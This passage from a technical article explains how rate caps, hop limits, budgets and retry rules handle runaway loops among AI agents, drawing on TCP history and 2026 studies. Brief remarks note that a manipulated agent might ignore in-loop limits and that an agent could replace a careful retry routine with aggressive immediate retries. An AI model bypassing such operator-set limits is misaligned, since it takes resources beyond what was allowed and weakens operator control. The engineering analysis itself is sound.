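Agents can also start other agents by assigning them tasks. If every agent started three more, the tenth round would contain 59,049 agents. By default, GitHub lets a workflow make only one such assignment. This keeps the loop gain at or below one, so the number of agents can't multiply, but one agent can still hand work to the next in a long chain. GitHub also limits each agent's run to 20 minutes by default. Customers can set a time after which a workflow stops running, which can end a chain even if every run is short.

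Only a few of the measures on GitHub's page limit speed. One is a fixed ten-second delay between assignments, for customers who allow more than one. Another is an optional cap on how often each user can trigger a workflow, for example five times an hour. By default, the cap exempts anyone with permission to change the project's code, so it would not restrain a loop running under a project member's account.

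AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs short programs in response to events, detects loops with a hop count, which is the number of times the same chain of events has started a program. Lambda stops the chain after about 16 runs. Only some other Amazon services pass the count along with the event, so Lambda can't detect a loop that runs through a service that doesn't.

Most toolkits for building agents count steps or turns. Besides the OpenAI toolkit mentioned earlier, *When Agents Do Not Stop* lists LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI, which cap the number of rounds or steps an agent can take. LangChain's documentation warns that an agent may loop forever if a developer switches its cap off.

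### When a turn cap misses the loop

A turn cap can also miss a loop within a single program. Suppose one agent has at most ten turns to write a report. A second agent reviews the report and sends it back if it finds a fault, which gives the writer ten new turns. If the reviewer always finds a fault, the two agents can continue forever, even though the writer never exceeds its cap. To prevent this, the developer needs to limit the number of rejections.

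Hou and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China built a program called IAL-Scan to find such mistakes in source code before anyone runs it. (IAL stands for infinite agentic loop.) It works in several steps:

1. It records where the code calls a model, uses a tool, starts another agent, adds to a stored conversation or sets a limit.
2. It draws a graph of which steps can lead to which others. This includes connections that a toolkit makes behind the scenes.
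3. It looks for circles in the graph that repeat something costly or keep adding to what the agent has to read.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole circle. A condition such as "stop when the model no longer asks for a tool" does not count, because the model might never stop asking.
5. It has a language model remove cases that look harmless.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python projects that contained agents. The first four steps produced 340 possible loops, and the language model reduced these to 74. Two researchers then read the code and confirmed that 68 of the loops, spread over 47 projects, had no effective limit. The other six had a limit, but IAL-Scan had failed to connect it with the loop. In one of them, the toolkit stopped after three rounds by default.

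One confirmed case was in a virtual assistant that the chip maker Nvidia publishes as an example for other developers. If the language model neither calls a tool nor returns text, the assistant adds a request for a real answer to the conversation and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and the conversation grows with each one. The researchers class this as an unlimited tool-call loop, one of 16 among the 68 loops. Another 17 were unlimited retries, and 14 were conversations between several agents without a cap on turns. Five of the 68 could also use up a rate limit set by an outside service.

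The 47 projects, about 0.7 percent of the total, contain programs that could run without end. The researchers confirmed each case by reading code and did not measure how many of the programs had done so. The share of faulty projects could be higher than 0.7 percent, because the researchers looked for missed cases only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found something suspicious. Using two other methods based on language models, they confirmed seven more loops there. They did not check the other 6,285 projects this way, so nobody knows how many loops IAL-Scan missed in them. The results also vary somewhat between runs because the last step uses a language model. When the researchers repeated the whole analysis twice, it found 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

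Reading the code also can't reveal every kind of loop. IAL-Scan ignores agents that stay within the program's rules but make no progress, such as two agents that keep thanking each other, unless the code shows that nothing will stop them. It also examines each project separately, so it would have missed the loop between the shop's agent and the carrier's. Each program receives a message, writes one answer and finishes. The loop appears only when the two programs are connected, and neither company has the other's code.

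Documented loops between agents in everyday use are harder to find than code that would permit them. Hou and colleagues cite users' complaints about two toolkits. A CrewAI user reported in 2024 that letting agents delegate tasks led to an infinite loop. The other complaint described a LangGraph agent that repeated itself until the toolkit's limit on steps stopped it. No cap ended the nine-day exchange in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues.

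## Whether a rate cap can stop a feedback loop

A rate cap can affect a loop only by changing how many messages get through and when, since it neither counts hops nor forbids replies. A simple model of a loop needs two numbers: the loop gain g, which is the average number of replies each message triggers, and the delay d between a message and its replies.

### How gain and delay shape a loop

If each message triggers g replies on average, one opening message leads to g replies in the first round, g<sup>2</sup> in the second and g<sup>n</sup> in the nth. When g is below one, the rounds shrink and the whole exchange averages 1 + g + g<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − g) messages, which is ten when g is 0.9 and a hundred when g is 0.99. When g is above one, each round is larger than the last.

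This total doesn't depend on the delay. An exchange with a gain of 0.9 ends after about ten messages whether the agents reply within a second or a week. In a growing loop, the delay affects only how fast the traffic grows. With a gain of two and a delay of ten seconds, round 30 comes after five minutes and contains 2<sup>30</sup> messages, about 1.07 billion. With a delay of 100 seconds, the loop reaches that round after 50 minutes.

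The model describes averages, so a single exchange can go differently. If half of all messages trigger four replies and the other half none, the gain is two, but half of all opening messages go unanswered.

### What happens at the cap

Suppose 100 agents take part in the loop with a gain of two. Without a cap, they would send more than two billion messages in five minutes. A cap of one message a second per agent limits them to 30,000 in that time, plus whatever bursts the limiters allow (another 1,000 if each token bucket holds ten permits).

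The cap has no effect at first. If the messages spread evenly over the agents, the cap allows 1,000 in each ten-second round, and the loop doesn't reach that number until round ten, after 100 seconds. About 21,000 messages pass in the first five minutes.

Once traffic reaches the cap, the 1,000 messages in a round trigger 2,000 replies, and the limiter blocks half of them. Each message that passes therefore leads, on average, to one more that passes, so the effective gain is one. The same holds for any gain g above one, because the limiter lets through 1/g of the replies, and g × 1/g = 1.

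The cap can't hold the effective gain below one. If traffic fell under the cap, the limiter would stop refusing messages and the gain would return to two. The loop therefore settles at the cap, where it can send 8.64 million messages a day. Tightening the cap tenfold would reduce this to 864,000 a day without ending the loop. Even if an operator deleted every message but one, traffic would return to the original cap after 100 seconds.

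### Discarding the excess or storing it

The loop between the shop and the carrier is easier to break, because it has a gain of one and only one message in transit. Under the same limit of one message a minute for each agent, the shop asks about the parcel, the carrier answers ten seconds later, and the shop's thank-you ten seconds after that exceeds the limit. If the limiter discards the thank-you and the shop's agent doesn't try again, the carrier's agent has nothing to answer and the loop ends. If the shop's agent waits until the limit allows the message, or resends it later, the loop continues at the slower pace. A limit this strict would also discard a second question that the shop needed answered.

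A queue makes the loop with a gain of two harder to end. If the 100 agents store their excess replies, 1,000 messages pass in each round and another 1,000 join the queue. After an hour at the cap, about 360,000 are waiting. The operator then changes the agents' instructions so that each message triggers only half a reply on average. If the limiter had discarded the excess, the last 1,000 messages would lead to about 1,000 more, and the traffic would fade within two minutes. With the queue, the 360,000 stored messages still have to pass, along with about 360,000 more that they trigger, which takes two hours at 100 a second.

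If the operator only switches the agents off overnight and restarts them with their old instructions, the stored messages restart the loop at full speed.

Backlogs also cause long delays in ordinary traffic. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* describes a customer whose traffic suddenly rises and an operator who needs 30 minutes to control it. If messages arrive at ten times the rate the receiving servers can handle, clearing the queue may take 300 minutes. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns that servers with long queues end up working on requests that the sender has already abandoned.

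The time needed to clear a backlog is its size divided by the spare capacity. InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* points out that a system built for exactly its normal traffic therefore never clears one. If ordinary messages took up 80 of the 100 places available each second, clearing the loop's 720,000 messages would take ten hours.

Some of Amazon's systems move old or excess messages to a second queue, or drop expendable messages past a certain age. An expiry time would work well for the loop. If messages expired after a minute, at most 6,000 of the stored ones could still get through.

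### A loop in a price

Some loops multiply a quantity, such as a price, instead of the number of messages. In April 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, wanted to buy a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules from the daily price changes. Once a day, profnath slightly undercut its rival, bordeebook, by setting its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book and wanted a large enough margin to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it.

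Each price change triggered one other, so the loop's gain in messages was one. Its gain in price was the product of the two factors, about 1.268, so both prices rose by 27 percent a day and doubled roughly every three days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed at $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. If the sellers had kept their rules, the higher price would have taken about 51 days to climb back to its peak.

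A limit of one price change a day for each seller would have allowed all of this. A limit of one change a week would have stretched the 51 days to 51 weeks, but the price would have passed through the same values, because the cap doesn't change the gain per round.

Eisen observed that neither seller's program had a "sanity check" on its prices. A maximum price would have ended the rise. Both prices would have fallen if profnath had increased its discount to more than about 21 percent below its rival's price, because the product of the two factors would then have been below one.

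### When a delay causes overshoot

Slowing a loop can also make it worse. In the loops above, each round pushes further in the same direction, but other loops correct errors, and late information can harm those.

In a hypothetical example, one agent reports every minute how many of a company's servers are running, and another starts or stops servers to bring the number to 100. If ten servers fail and the report is up to date, the second agent starts ten more, and the number is back to 100 a minute later.

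Now a rate limit delays every report by one minute. The second agent starts ten servers when it learns of the failure, then another ten because the next report still shows 90. This brings the number of servers to 100 and, a minute later, to 110. The agent also corrects the excess too late, so the number repeats the cycle 90, 90, 100, 110, 110, 100 indefinitely. With reports two minutes late, the swings grow. The number rises to 120, falls to 60 and then goes further in each direction.

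This happens because the agent corrects too strongly given the delay in its reports. If it corrected only a quarter of the reported gap each minute, the number would settle at 100 in both cases. A developer who tuned the agent without throttling might not discover the problem until a rate limit delayed the reports.

Pilots can have a similar problem in aircraft whose control surfaces can move only so many degrees a second. If a pilot moves the stick faster than that, the surface falls behind. The pilot sees too little response and pulls harder, so the nose rises too far, and the correction in the other direction also comes late. The aircraft may swing up and down for as long as the pilot keeps correcting. Gentle movements don't reach the limit, so the fault can stay hidden until the pilot has to react quickly. A rate limit on agents can likewise go unnoticed when traffic is light, then delay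 their reports when many agents need to send corrections at once.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers oscillated. The paper traces such failures to components that disturb one another as each tries to stabilise itself.

### When slowing a loop helps

A cap gives people time to act. The number of messages sent before someone intervenes is at most the cap multiplied by the time until they intervene, plus the initial bursts. If an operator takes 30 minutes, the 100 agents can send about 180,000 messages, which cost $3,600 at the two cents a message assumed earlier. If the loop starts at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, they can send 22.7 million messages, which cost about $454,000.

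The value of a cap therefore depends heavily on how soon someone notices the loop. Refusals can serve as an alarm. The loop with a gain of two starts to cause them after 100 seconds, but the parcel loop would cause none under most limits.

Slowing the loop also helps when the gain will soon fall for some other reason. For example, if the agents are haggling over concert tickets and will stop when the sale closes in an hour, the cap limits the whole exchange to about 360,000 messages. With a queue, the total could exceed that limit unless the agents ignored the stored messages after the sale.

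A rate cap can stop a loop that needs heavy traffic to sustain itself. For example, agents might send a reminder whenever a reply takes more than a minute. When traffic is light, replies arrive in time and the agents send no reminders. After a sudden rush, replies are late and the reminders add to the load, which delays the next replies.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a similar loop with repeated requests. Their server can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. A sender repeats any request still unanswered after four steps. The system recovers from a small surge, but after a large one, repeats fill the queue and the overload continues even when new requests have returned to 30 per step. The server also wastes part of its capacity on repeats of requests it has already answered.

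With the same numbers, a cap that admitted 34 requests per step and discarded the rest would end this loop. The server would answer every admitted request immediately, so it would no longer waste capacity on repeats. Since only 30 new requests arrive per step, the number of unanswered requests would fall by four per step. A cap of 40 would not help, because the queue could still grow by five per step.

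Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer another remedy, in which the server handles original requests before repeats. A limiter could even cause such a loop by delaying replies long enough to trigger reminders.

### Limits that end a loop

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends throttling for sustained heavy use but cutoffs for individual runaway sessions, so that "pathological sessions" are "stopped rather than slowed". It also recommends enforcing these limits outside the agent's control loop, so that someone who manipulates the agent can't make it ignore them.

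The table compares a rate cap with four kinds of cutoff. It assumes a ten-second delay and 100 agents in the growing loop.

| Control | Loop about the parcel, gain of one | Growing loop, gain of two |
|---|---|---|
| Rate cap of one message a second for each agent | Never applies | Continues at 100 messages a second |
| Hop limit of 10 | 11 messages | 2,047 messages |
| Budget of 1,000 messages for the conversation, never renewed | 1,000 messages in under three hours | 1,000 messages in about 90 seconds |
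| Circuit breaker that stops an agent after three refused or failed messages in a row | Never applies | Starts to stop agents after about 100 seconds, when the rate cap begins to refuse messages |
| Stop after ten messages without progress | 10 messages | 10 messages, if all branches share one count |

A hop limit gives little protection when the gain is high, as with Bernstein's forwarded mail. AWS Lambda's limit of about 16 runs, for example, would allow 65,535 runs in total if every run started two more and each branch kept its own count. Lambda's check is on by default, and AWS (2026) announced on August 31 that it now works in all commercial AWS regions.

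A budget limits the total regardless of the loop's gain, as long as nothing refills the budget. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) analyses tasks like the earlier example of the writer and reviewer, where each rejection gives a fresh set of attempts to the steps that must run again. If each step has its own allowance of rejections and that allowance also refills, two steps can return work to each other forever without either running out.

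One solution is to set a single allowance of R rejections for the whole task. Each rejection refills the attempts but permanently uses up one of the R, so the attempts can be refilled at most R times. The maximum number of attempts is (R + 1) times the sum of the steps' individual limits. For example, three steps with four attempts each allow at most 12 attempts without rejections and 36 with two rejections. An operator can calculate this maximum before the task begins.

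Chen, Lyu and colleagues built a system that combines budgets with checks on progress (*Bounded Autonomy*, 2026). A program outside the agent divides the task into fixed steps and gives each step a single allowance of language-model tokens, estimated from harmless runs. Before each model call, the program reserves the most tokens the call could use, and afterwards it deducts the number actually used. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent brings no new allowance. A failed step can draw on a small recovery budget, which all the steps share and which is never refilled.

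The researchers tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks in fields such as retail and telecoms. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan but none of these controls. On harmless tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents succeeded 76 percent of the time and used almost the same number of tokens. When tools returned extremely long text, the controls cut token use by up to 77 percent.

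The controls saved much less when the agent received false timeout errors, which were meant to provoke endless retries. The saving was 5.1 percent at the highest intensity. This is weak evidence about runaway loops, because each task included at most four injected errors. Without controls, the agent used 218,300 tokens with these errors and 179,400 with no errors, so there was little excess to prevent.

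Abrupt cutoffs also reduced task completion in the tests. On tasks with false timeouts, the controlled agent completed 31 percent without the recovery budget and 55 percent with it. A hard limit that ends a loop can also cut off a task that the agent could have finished, so the operator needs some way to resume the work.

Chen and colleagues assume that one operator controls every model and tool call. The shop and the carrier have no common operator, but either company can end their loop on its own. The carrier could allow its agent 30 replies per parcel number and then pass the case to a person. It would have to count replies by parcel number, not by session.

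A circuit breaker blocks further calls after a set number of failures. In *MANTA* (2026), a design for teams of agents that change how they work together, an agent can't use any more tools in the current stage after the same tool fails three times in a row. For search tools, two failures are enough. The other agents continue, so one broken tool doesn't stop the whole task. But a breaker that counts failures can't detect the loop about the parcel, because every message in it arrives and receives a polite answer.

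A progress check can catch such a loop if it measures the right thing. *MANTA* includes a check that steers the agent towards reading or answering after consecutive searches return the same results. Comparing messages this way might miss an exchange of thank-you notes with slightly different wording. Chen and colleagues' system checks instead for changes in outside records, such as the status of an order. For the shop and the carrier, the obvious record is the parcel's tracking status. If it hasn't changed after ten messages, another ten are unlikely to help. The check should count messages, not days, because a parcel can wait at customs for a week without any fault in the conversation.

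These checks can themselves be faulty. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined a catalogue of automated tasks they had already released and found 47 checks that could approve work without properly testing it. One was meant to detect invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations from sources on its own list, so it never examined invented citations from other sources. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 defects in the researchers' test set, but they missed 23.3 percent of defects of a new kind when tested without further changes. A fixed message budget doesn't depend on judging the quality of the work, so it can still end the loop when a progress check fails.

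## Senders that slow themselves down, from TCP to retrying agents

The receiving service enforces a rate limit, whatever the sender does. The internet began without such limits. Its routers forward the packets they can and drop the rest, and since the late 1980s the network has relied on senders to slow themselves down when it is congested. Programs that wait before retrying a refused request follow the same idea.

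### The collapse of 1986

The internet had about 10,000 users in 1986, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history by ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network. In October of that year, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. At that speed, a page of 2,000 characters would have taken almost seven minutes to send, instead of half a second. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes the slowdown as the first of a series of "congestion collapses".

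The computers used TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which divides data into packets and resends any packet the receiver doesn't confirm in time. As traffic grew, packets waited longer in the routers' queues and the confirmations came late. The senders treated the delayed packets as lost and sent copies, which made the queues longer still. Jacobson calculated that the timer suggested in the TCP standard could cope with a load of at most 30 percent of capacity. He compared resending delayed packets above that load to "pouring gasoline on a fire".

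Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels changed the TCP software in the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Four of their changes matter here:

1. The sender measures how much the round-trip time varies, as well as its average, and waits longer for a confirmation when the times are erratic.
2. If it has to repeat the same packet several times, it multiplies the wait after each attempt. This is exponential backoff.
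3. A new connection starts with one packet and adds another for each confirmation, so the number in transit doubles every round trip.
4. The sender limits its unconfirmed packets to a number called the window. It adds one packet to the window per round trip while all goes well, and halves the window after a loss.

In one test, four machines each sent a megabyte over a shared link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. With the old software, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and useless copies took up about a quarter of the link. One transfer got 8 kilobytes a second and another got only 0.5. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and useful data filled the link. Two transfers still ran faster than the other two, at 8 kilobytes a second compared with 4.5, because the receiving computers ran different versions of TCP.

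### Small increases and large cuts

This worked without any changes to routers because a lost packet already signaled congestion. Damage in transit destroyed fewer than one packet in a hundred on most paths, so a missing packet usually meant that a queue had overflowed. There is no matching signal when capacity becomes free, so a sender can only find out by increasing its window until it causes another loss.

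*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) showed that adding a constant and cutting by a fraction also leads to fair shares. Suppose two senders share a link that carries 100 packets per round trip, and one sends 80 while the other sends 20. When the link overflows, both halve their windows, to 40 and 10, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 to 30. Both then add one packet per round trip, which leaves the gap unchanged, and after 25 round trips they fill the link again at 65 and 35.

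| When the link is full | First sender | Second sender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| After one cut | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| After two cuts | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| After three cuts | 53.8 | 46.3 | 7.5 |
| After four cuts | 51.9 | 48.1 | 3.8 |

Neither sender needs to detect the other or measure its rate. Some other rules would not close the gap between them. If both senders cut by five packets instead of by half, they would go from 80 and 20 to 75 and 15 and back again, and the gap would stay at 60. If both increased and cut their rates by percentages, the first would always send four times as much as the second. *Dynamics of TCP*, a textbook chapter, makes the same argument about the gap for TCP's windows.

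Chiu and Jain assume that both senders receive the same signal and react to it at the same time, but on a real link, an overflowing queue may drop packets from only one of them. Senders with shorter round trips also speed up faster, because each sender adds one packet per round trip. Floyd and Fall (1999) note in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* that a connection's speed varies inversely with its round-trip time, so a sender with twice the round-trip time gets about half the speed. Jacobson wrote that the senders' rules could keep traffic within the network's capacity but could not ensure fair shares.

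### What a sender gains by not slowing down

Nothing forces a sender to halve its window. If one sender ignores losses, the others slow down and leave it more of the link. Floyd and Fall simulated three TCP connections sharing a 1.5-megabit-per-second link with a program that sent over UDP at a constant rate. As the UDP program's rate was raised, the TCP connections got less of the link, until the program effectively shut them out.

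*Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000), an internet standards document, reports a variant of this simulation in which the UDP packets had to continue over a much slower link, with about nine percent of the shared link's capacity. When the UDP program sent at about half the shared link's capacity, UDP packets that arrived used 8.4 percent of that capacity and TCP data used 38.1 percent. When it sent at 131.5 percent, it got no more data through, still 8.4 percent, but the TCP connections' share fell to 2.4 percent. Almost nine-tenths of the shared link's capacity was then carrying either packets that the next router would discard or nothing useful.

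A sender can also get more bandwidth without breaking TCP's rules, by opening several connections to the same place. If ten similar connections share a link and nine belong to one sender, that sender gets about 90 percent of the bandwidth, even though each of its connections halves its window after a loss. Floyd mentions web browsers that had done this, and warns of a spiral in which each new browser is more aggressive than the last.

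If the other sender also opens nine connections, the shares return to 50 percent each, but the link loses more packets than before. Floyd and Fall use the rule that a TCP connection's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its loss rate. With 18 connections instead of two, each runs at a ninth of its former speed, which takes about 81 times as many losses per packet. A loss rate of 0.1 percent would rise to roughly eight percent. The web standard of the time therefore recommended that single-user programs keep at most two connections to any server, but browser developers could ignore this advice.

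Akella, Seshan and colleagues studied the effects of such selfishness in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*. They analysed a game in which every sender adjusts its own rules for increasing and cutting its sending rate to get as much data through as possible. They looked for Nash equilibria, in which no sender can gain by changing its behaviour alone. These equilibria were reasonably efficient with an older version of TCP and simple router queues, but very inefficient with newer versions of TCP.

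A plausible explanation is that the older TCP recovered slowly when it lost several packets at once, so aggressive senders hurt themselves. The newer versions recover faster, so aggression hurts them less. Similarly, constant retrying against an API's rate limit hurts a sender less where refused requests don't use up quota, as at n8n.

Senders have also become less alike since 1988. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes later designs, including Google's BBR, that use rising delay as a sign of congestion before any packet is lost. CUBIC, the usual method on Linux, still reacts mainly to losses. When BBR and CUBIC share a link, they don't cut their sending rates by the same fraction at the same moment, so the argument about the shrinking gap no longer applies. Either could end up with more than half the link's capacity, depending on the length of the router's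 queue and other conditions.

### What routers can enforce

Fair queueing is one way to protect senders that slow themselves down. The router keeps a separate queue for each flow, a stream of packets between the same two programs, and serves the queues in turn. When Floyd and Fall repeated their first simulation with this kind of method, the UDP program got about a quarter of the link however fast it sent. In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker argues more generally that the outcome among selfish users depends crucially on how the switches serve them.

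*The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control* asks whether senders could safely pursue only their own speed if routers divided the link fairly. Simulations by Floyd and Fall show that this can waste most of the link's capacity. With one TCP connection and three UDP programs whose packets continued over the slow link, fair queueing raised useful traffic from ten percent of the shared link's capacity to only 35 percent. The TCP connection received its fair quarter, and the slow link delivered about another nine percent. The rest of the capacity went to packets that never arrived. With nine UDP programs and one TCP connection, the network came close to collapse with or without fair queueing.

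Fair queueing also divides capacity among flows, and one person can have many. In the earlier example, the nine connections would get nine turns and the single connection would get one. Sergey Gorinsky argues that fair queueing fails as enforcement because an application can pose as several flows (quoted in Wroclawski, 2007, *why fair sharing?*, a post to a mailing list for network researchers). He would prefer to link fairness to the people behind the traffic, but thinks this would need a very different kind of network.

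Floyd and Fall proposed that routers should instead look for heavy senders that fail to slow down. One possible test applies when losses more than quadruple, which should make a correctly working TCP connection roughly halve its speed. If a heavy sender is still at 90 percent or more of its previous speed, the router restricts it until it has come down to half. The router could limit it to the speed of a sender that does slow down, or to less. A lower limit gives a stronger incentive to slow down, but does more harm if the router has misidentified the sender. The router also can't detect whether a sender has already slowed down because of losses elsewhere on the route.

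Floyd and Fall did not expect such tests to replace voluntary restraint, since the tests work only if offenders are few. But they thought some penalty was necessary. Only the network can punish users for taking too much of a link, because users can't identify the people they compete with.

### When refusals create more requests

A refused request often comes back. This means that a rate limit, which is supposed to reduce traffic, can also generate it.

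When several programs in a chain each retry failed requests, the number of requests multiplies. Suppose the shop's agent checks the missing parcel's status through a tool, which contacts the carrier's tracking service through a gateway. The agent tries up to three times, and the tool and the gateway each try up to three times for each request they receive. If the tracking service refuses every request, a single question leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. Longer waits between attempts would spread these out without reducing their number. If only the gateway retried, there would be three.

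A retry budget limits the total more flexibly by capping each program's retries at a share of its ordinary traffic, say ten percent. That is enough to retry a few failed requests. If everything fails, each of the three programs adds at most ten percent, so 100 original requests become about 133 instead of 2,700.

Exponential backoff is more common. A program waits one second after the first refusal, two after the second, then four, and so on, usually up to some maximum. On its own, this rule works badly when many programs start together. Suppose 100 agents send a request at the same moment to a service whose token bucket holds ten permits and gains ten a second. Ten get through immediately, and the other 90 return together one second later. Ten more succeed, and the remaining 80 return two seconds after that. Each wave empties the bucket, which refills in one second and can't store any more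 permits during the rest of the wait. The last ten agents get through after 511 seconds, although the bucket could have admitted all 100 in nine.

Jitter, a random change to each wait, breaks up the waves. If each agent waits a random time between zero and the current maximum, the requests spread out more with every round. Once that maximum reaches 16 seconds, 90 waiting agents would send fewer than six requests a second on average, which the bucket can easily admit.

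Backoff still restrains a sender much less than TCP does. After a loss, a TCP sender halves its window, which slows everything it sends on that connection. A program that backs off usually delays only the request that failed. It may send other requests at full speed in the meantime, and it starts the next one without waiting. If 100 agents have more work than the service can handle, backoff postpones the excess but does not reduce it. Jacobson argued that only exponential backoff would work for resent packets, but added that even this can't guarantee stability in theory when the number of users is unlimited.

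Retries can also keep a service overloaded after the original cause has gone, as in the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues. Engineers call this a metastable failure. The simulated server could handle 35 requests per time step and usually received 30 new ones. If every request led to three attempts, those 30 would become 90. To be sure of ending the overload, an operator would have to reduce new requests to 11 per step, or 33 attempts in total. With a retry budget of ten percent, the usual 30 requests plus retries could never exceed 33, so the server would recover by itself.

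The collapse of 1986 was similar. Floyd and Fall describe it as a stable condition in which useful traffic can stay at a small fraction of normal. The collapse they simulated with UDP, however, ends as soon as the senders reduce their load.

### Eleven coding agents on one key

In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe agents competing for a single account. On April 15, 2026, they started 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write scripts that demonstrate security flaws. All 11 shared an API key and a network proxy, a program that forwards requests. Three failed partway through, after using about 45,000 tokens each.

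Two of the agents failed because a connection dropped, and one because it received a 502, an error that a server returns when it gets no valid response from the server behind it. None received a 429, so Anthropic's rate limit may not have contributed. The shared network proxy could have been the cause. Agyemang and colleagues state that all 11 agents would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart, but they report no experiment that tested this.

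The proposed remedy, HiveMind, is a proxy that coordinates all the agents' requests. It limits how many are in progress at once and pauses when the service reports that little quota is left. Following TCP's rule, it gradually raises the number of simultaneous requests while replies are fast, and halves it when replies become slow or an error arrives. If a request fails, HiveMind retries it with exponential backoff and jitter, and the agent only has to wait longer. HiveMind also sets token budgets and priorities, and stops all traffic for ten seconds when at least half of recent requests have failed.

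HiveMind's tests mainly used simulated agents and a mock server that imitated the limits and errors of a commercial service. With five agents, none failed, with or without HiveMind. In the six scenarios with ten or more agents, 73 to 100 percent of agents failed without coordination, compared with 0 to 18 percent with HiveMind.

They also switched off parts of the system in a simulation of the original incident:

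| Setup | Agents that died, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| No coordination | 8 |
| Only the limit on simultaneous requests | 9 |
| Everything except retries | 7 |
| Everything except the limit on simultaneous requests | 0 |
| Full system, in this test | 0 |
| Full system, in the main test | 2 |

Limiting simultaneous requests did not help on its own, since 81.8 percent of the agents still died. Retries made the largest difference. But the full system lost two agents in one test and none in another, so differences of one or two agents mean little.

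The advantage of retries comes partly from the simulation's design, which compares a proxy that retries with agents that never do. Without HiveMind, a simulated agent stops at the first error it can't recover from. Agyemang and colleagues argue that separate retries would all arrive together and trigger the limit again. Jitter is designed to prevent this, but they did not test agents that each retried with it. A central proxy may well be better, because it can count all the requests on a key, but these results don't show by how much.

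The only tests of HiveMind with real models used two servers on the researchers' own equipment, with ten agents each. No agent failed in the reported comparisons, with or without HiveMind, because both servers queue excess requests. The tests confirmed that HiveMind adds little delay, under three milliseconds a request. Its benefit with a commercial service remains untested.

### Why voluntary restraint lasts on the internet

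TCP senders kept slowing themselves down mainly because users got that behavior by default. Jacobson's changes were part of an operating system, and according to Floyd and Fall, every proper version of TCP since 1988 has followed his limits on increases and cuts in the sending rate. Cheating meant altering the system's software or writing a new program, which most people had no reason to do.

Agents have no comparable default. Agyemang and colleagues compared five popular tools for building or running agents, including Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI, and concluded that none of them adjusts its sending rate to congestion. Developers can add retry software, but each developer decides how many times to retry and how long to wait. An agent that can write code and has an urgent task could also replace a careful retry routine with a loop that retries immediately, and it wouldn't need to modify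 the operating system to do so.

The signals are better than TCP's in some ways. A 429 means the sender has exceeded a limit, whereas a lost packet only suggests congestion, and Retry-After can give the exact wait. But a 429 can also mean that the month's budget has run out, and MCP doesn't specify how an agent should react to one. The slow loop between the shop and the carrier triggers no signal under most limits, so two agents that followed TCP's rules perfectly would keep thanking each other at the same speed.

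Within one company, restraint needs little enforcement, because the owner of 11 agents pays for any that fail and benefits if they take turns. A proxy like HiveMind therefore serves the owner's interest. Agents with different owners are like the TCP senders, since each can gain by holding back less than the others. An API service has an advantage over a router because it can recognise the sender by its key. It can refuse the excess, count refused requests against the quota, or ban programs that keep sending, as GitHub warns it may. But this divides capacity among the identities that the service counts, as fair queueing does, so an owner with nine accounts has the same advantage as a browser with nine connections.

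## What rate limits did on Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook is a forum for agents that opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has communities for different topics. Agents post, comment and vote, while people mostly watch. It started with hardly any rate limits and introduced several in its first six weeks. Researchers have since compared the traffic before and after each change, providing rare evidence on rate limits for traffic between agents that belong to thousands of different owners.

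Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and wakes it at regular intervals to work through a checklist. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how Moltbook uses this routine. The owner installs an add-on that puts a visit to Moltbook on the agent's checklist. On each visit, the agent downloads the current instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, perhaps by commenting on a new post or publishing one of its own. At first, agents visited about every four hours. On February 5, Moltbook changed the interval to 30 minutes, which raised an agent's daily visits from about six to 48.

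These scheduled visits, and scripts that ignored the schedule, seem to have produced far more of the traffic than runaway loops did. For *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 11.2 million comments from the first 61 days. Only 6.6 percent of them replied to another comment, so the average comment received fewer than 0.07 direct replies, a loop gain far below one. The true figure may be somewhat higher because the collection missed part of the longest threads.

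A few posts still drew more than 100,000 comments. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*, researchers at the security company Zenity Labs found that some posts stayed at the top of the forum for more than 17 days and that returning agents kept commenting on them.

### 1.5 million agents, 17,000 owners

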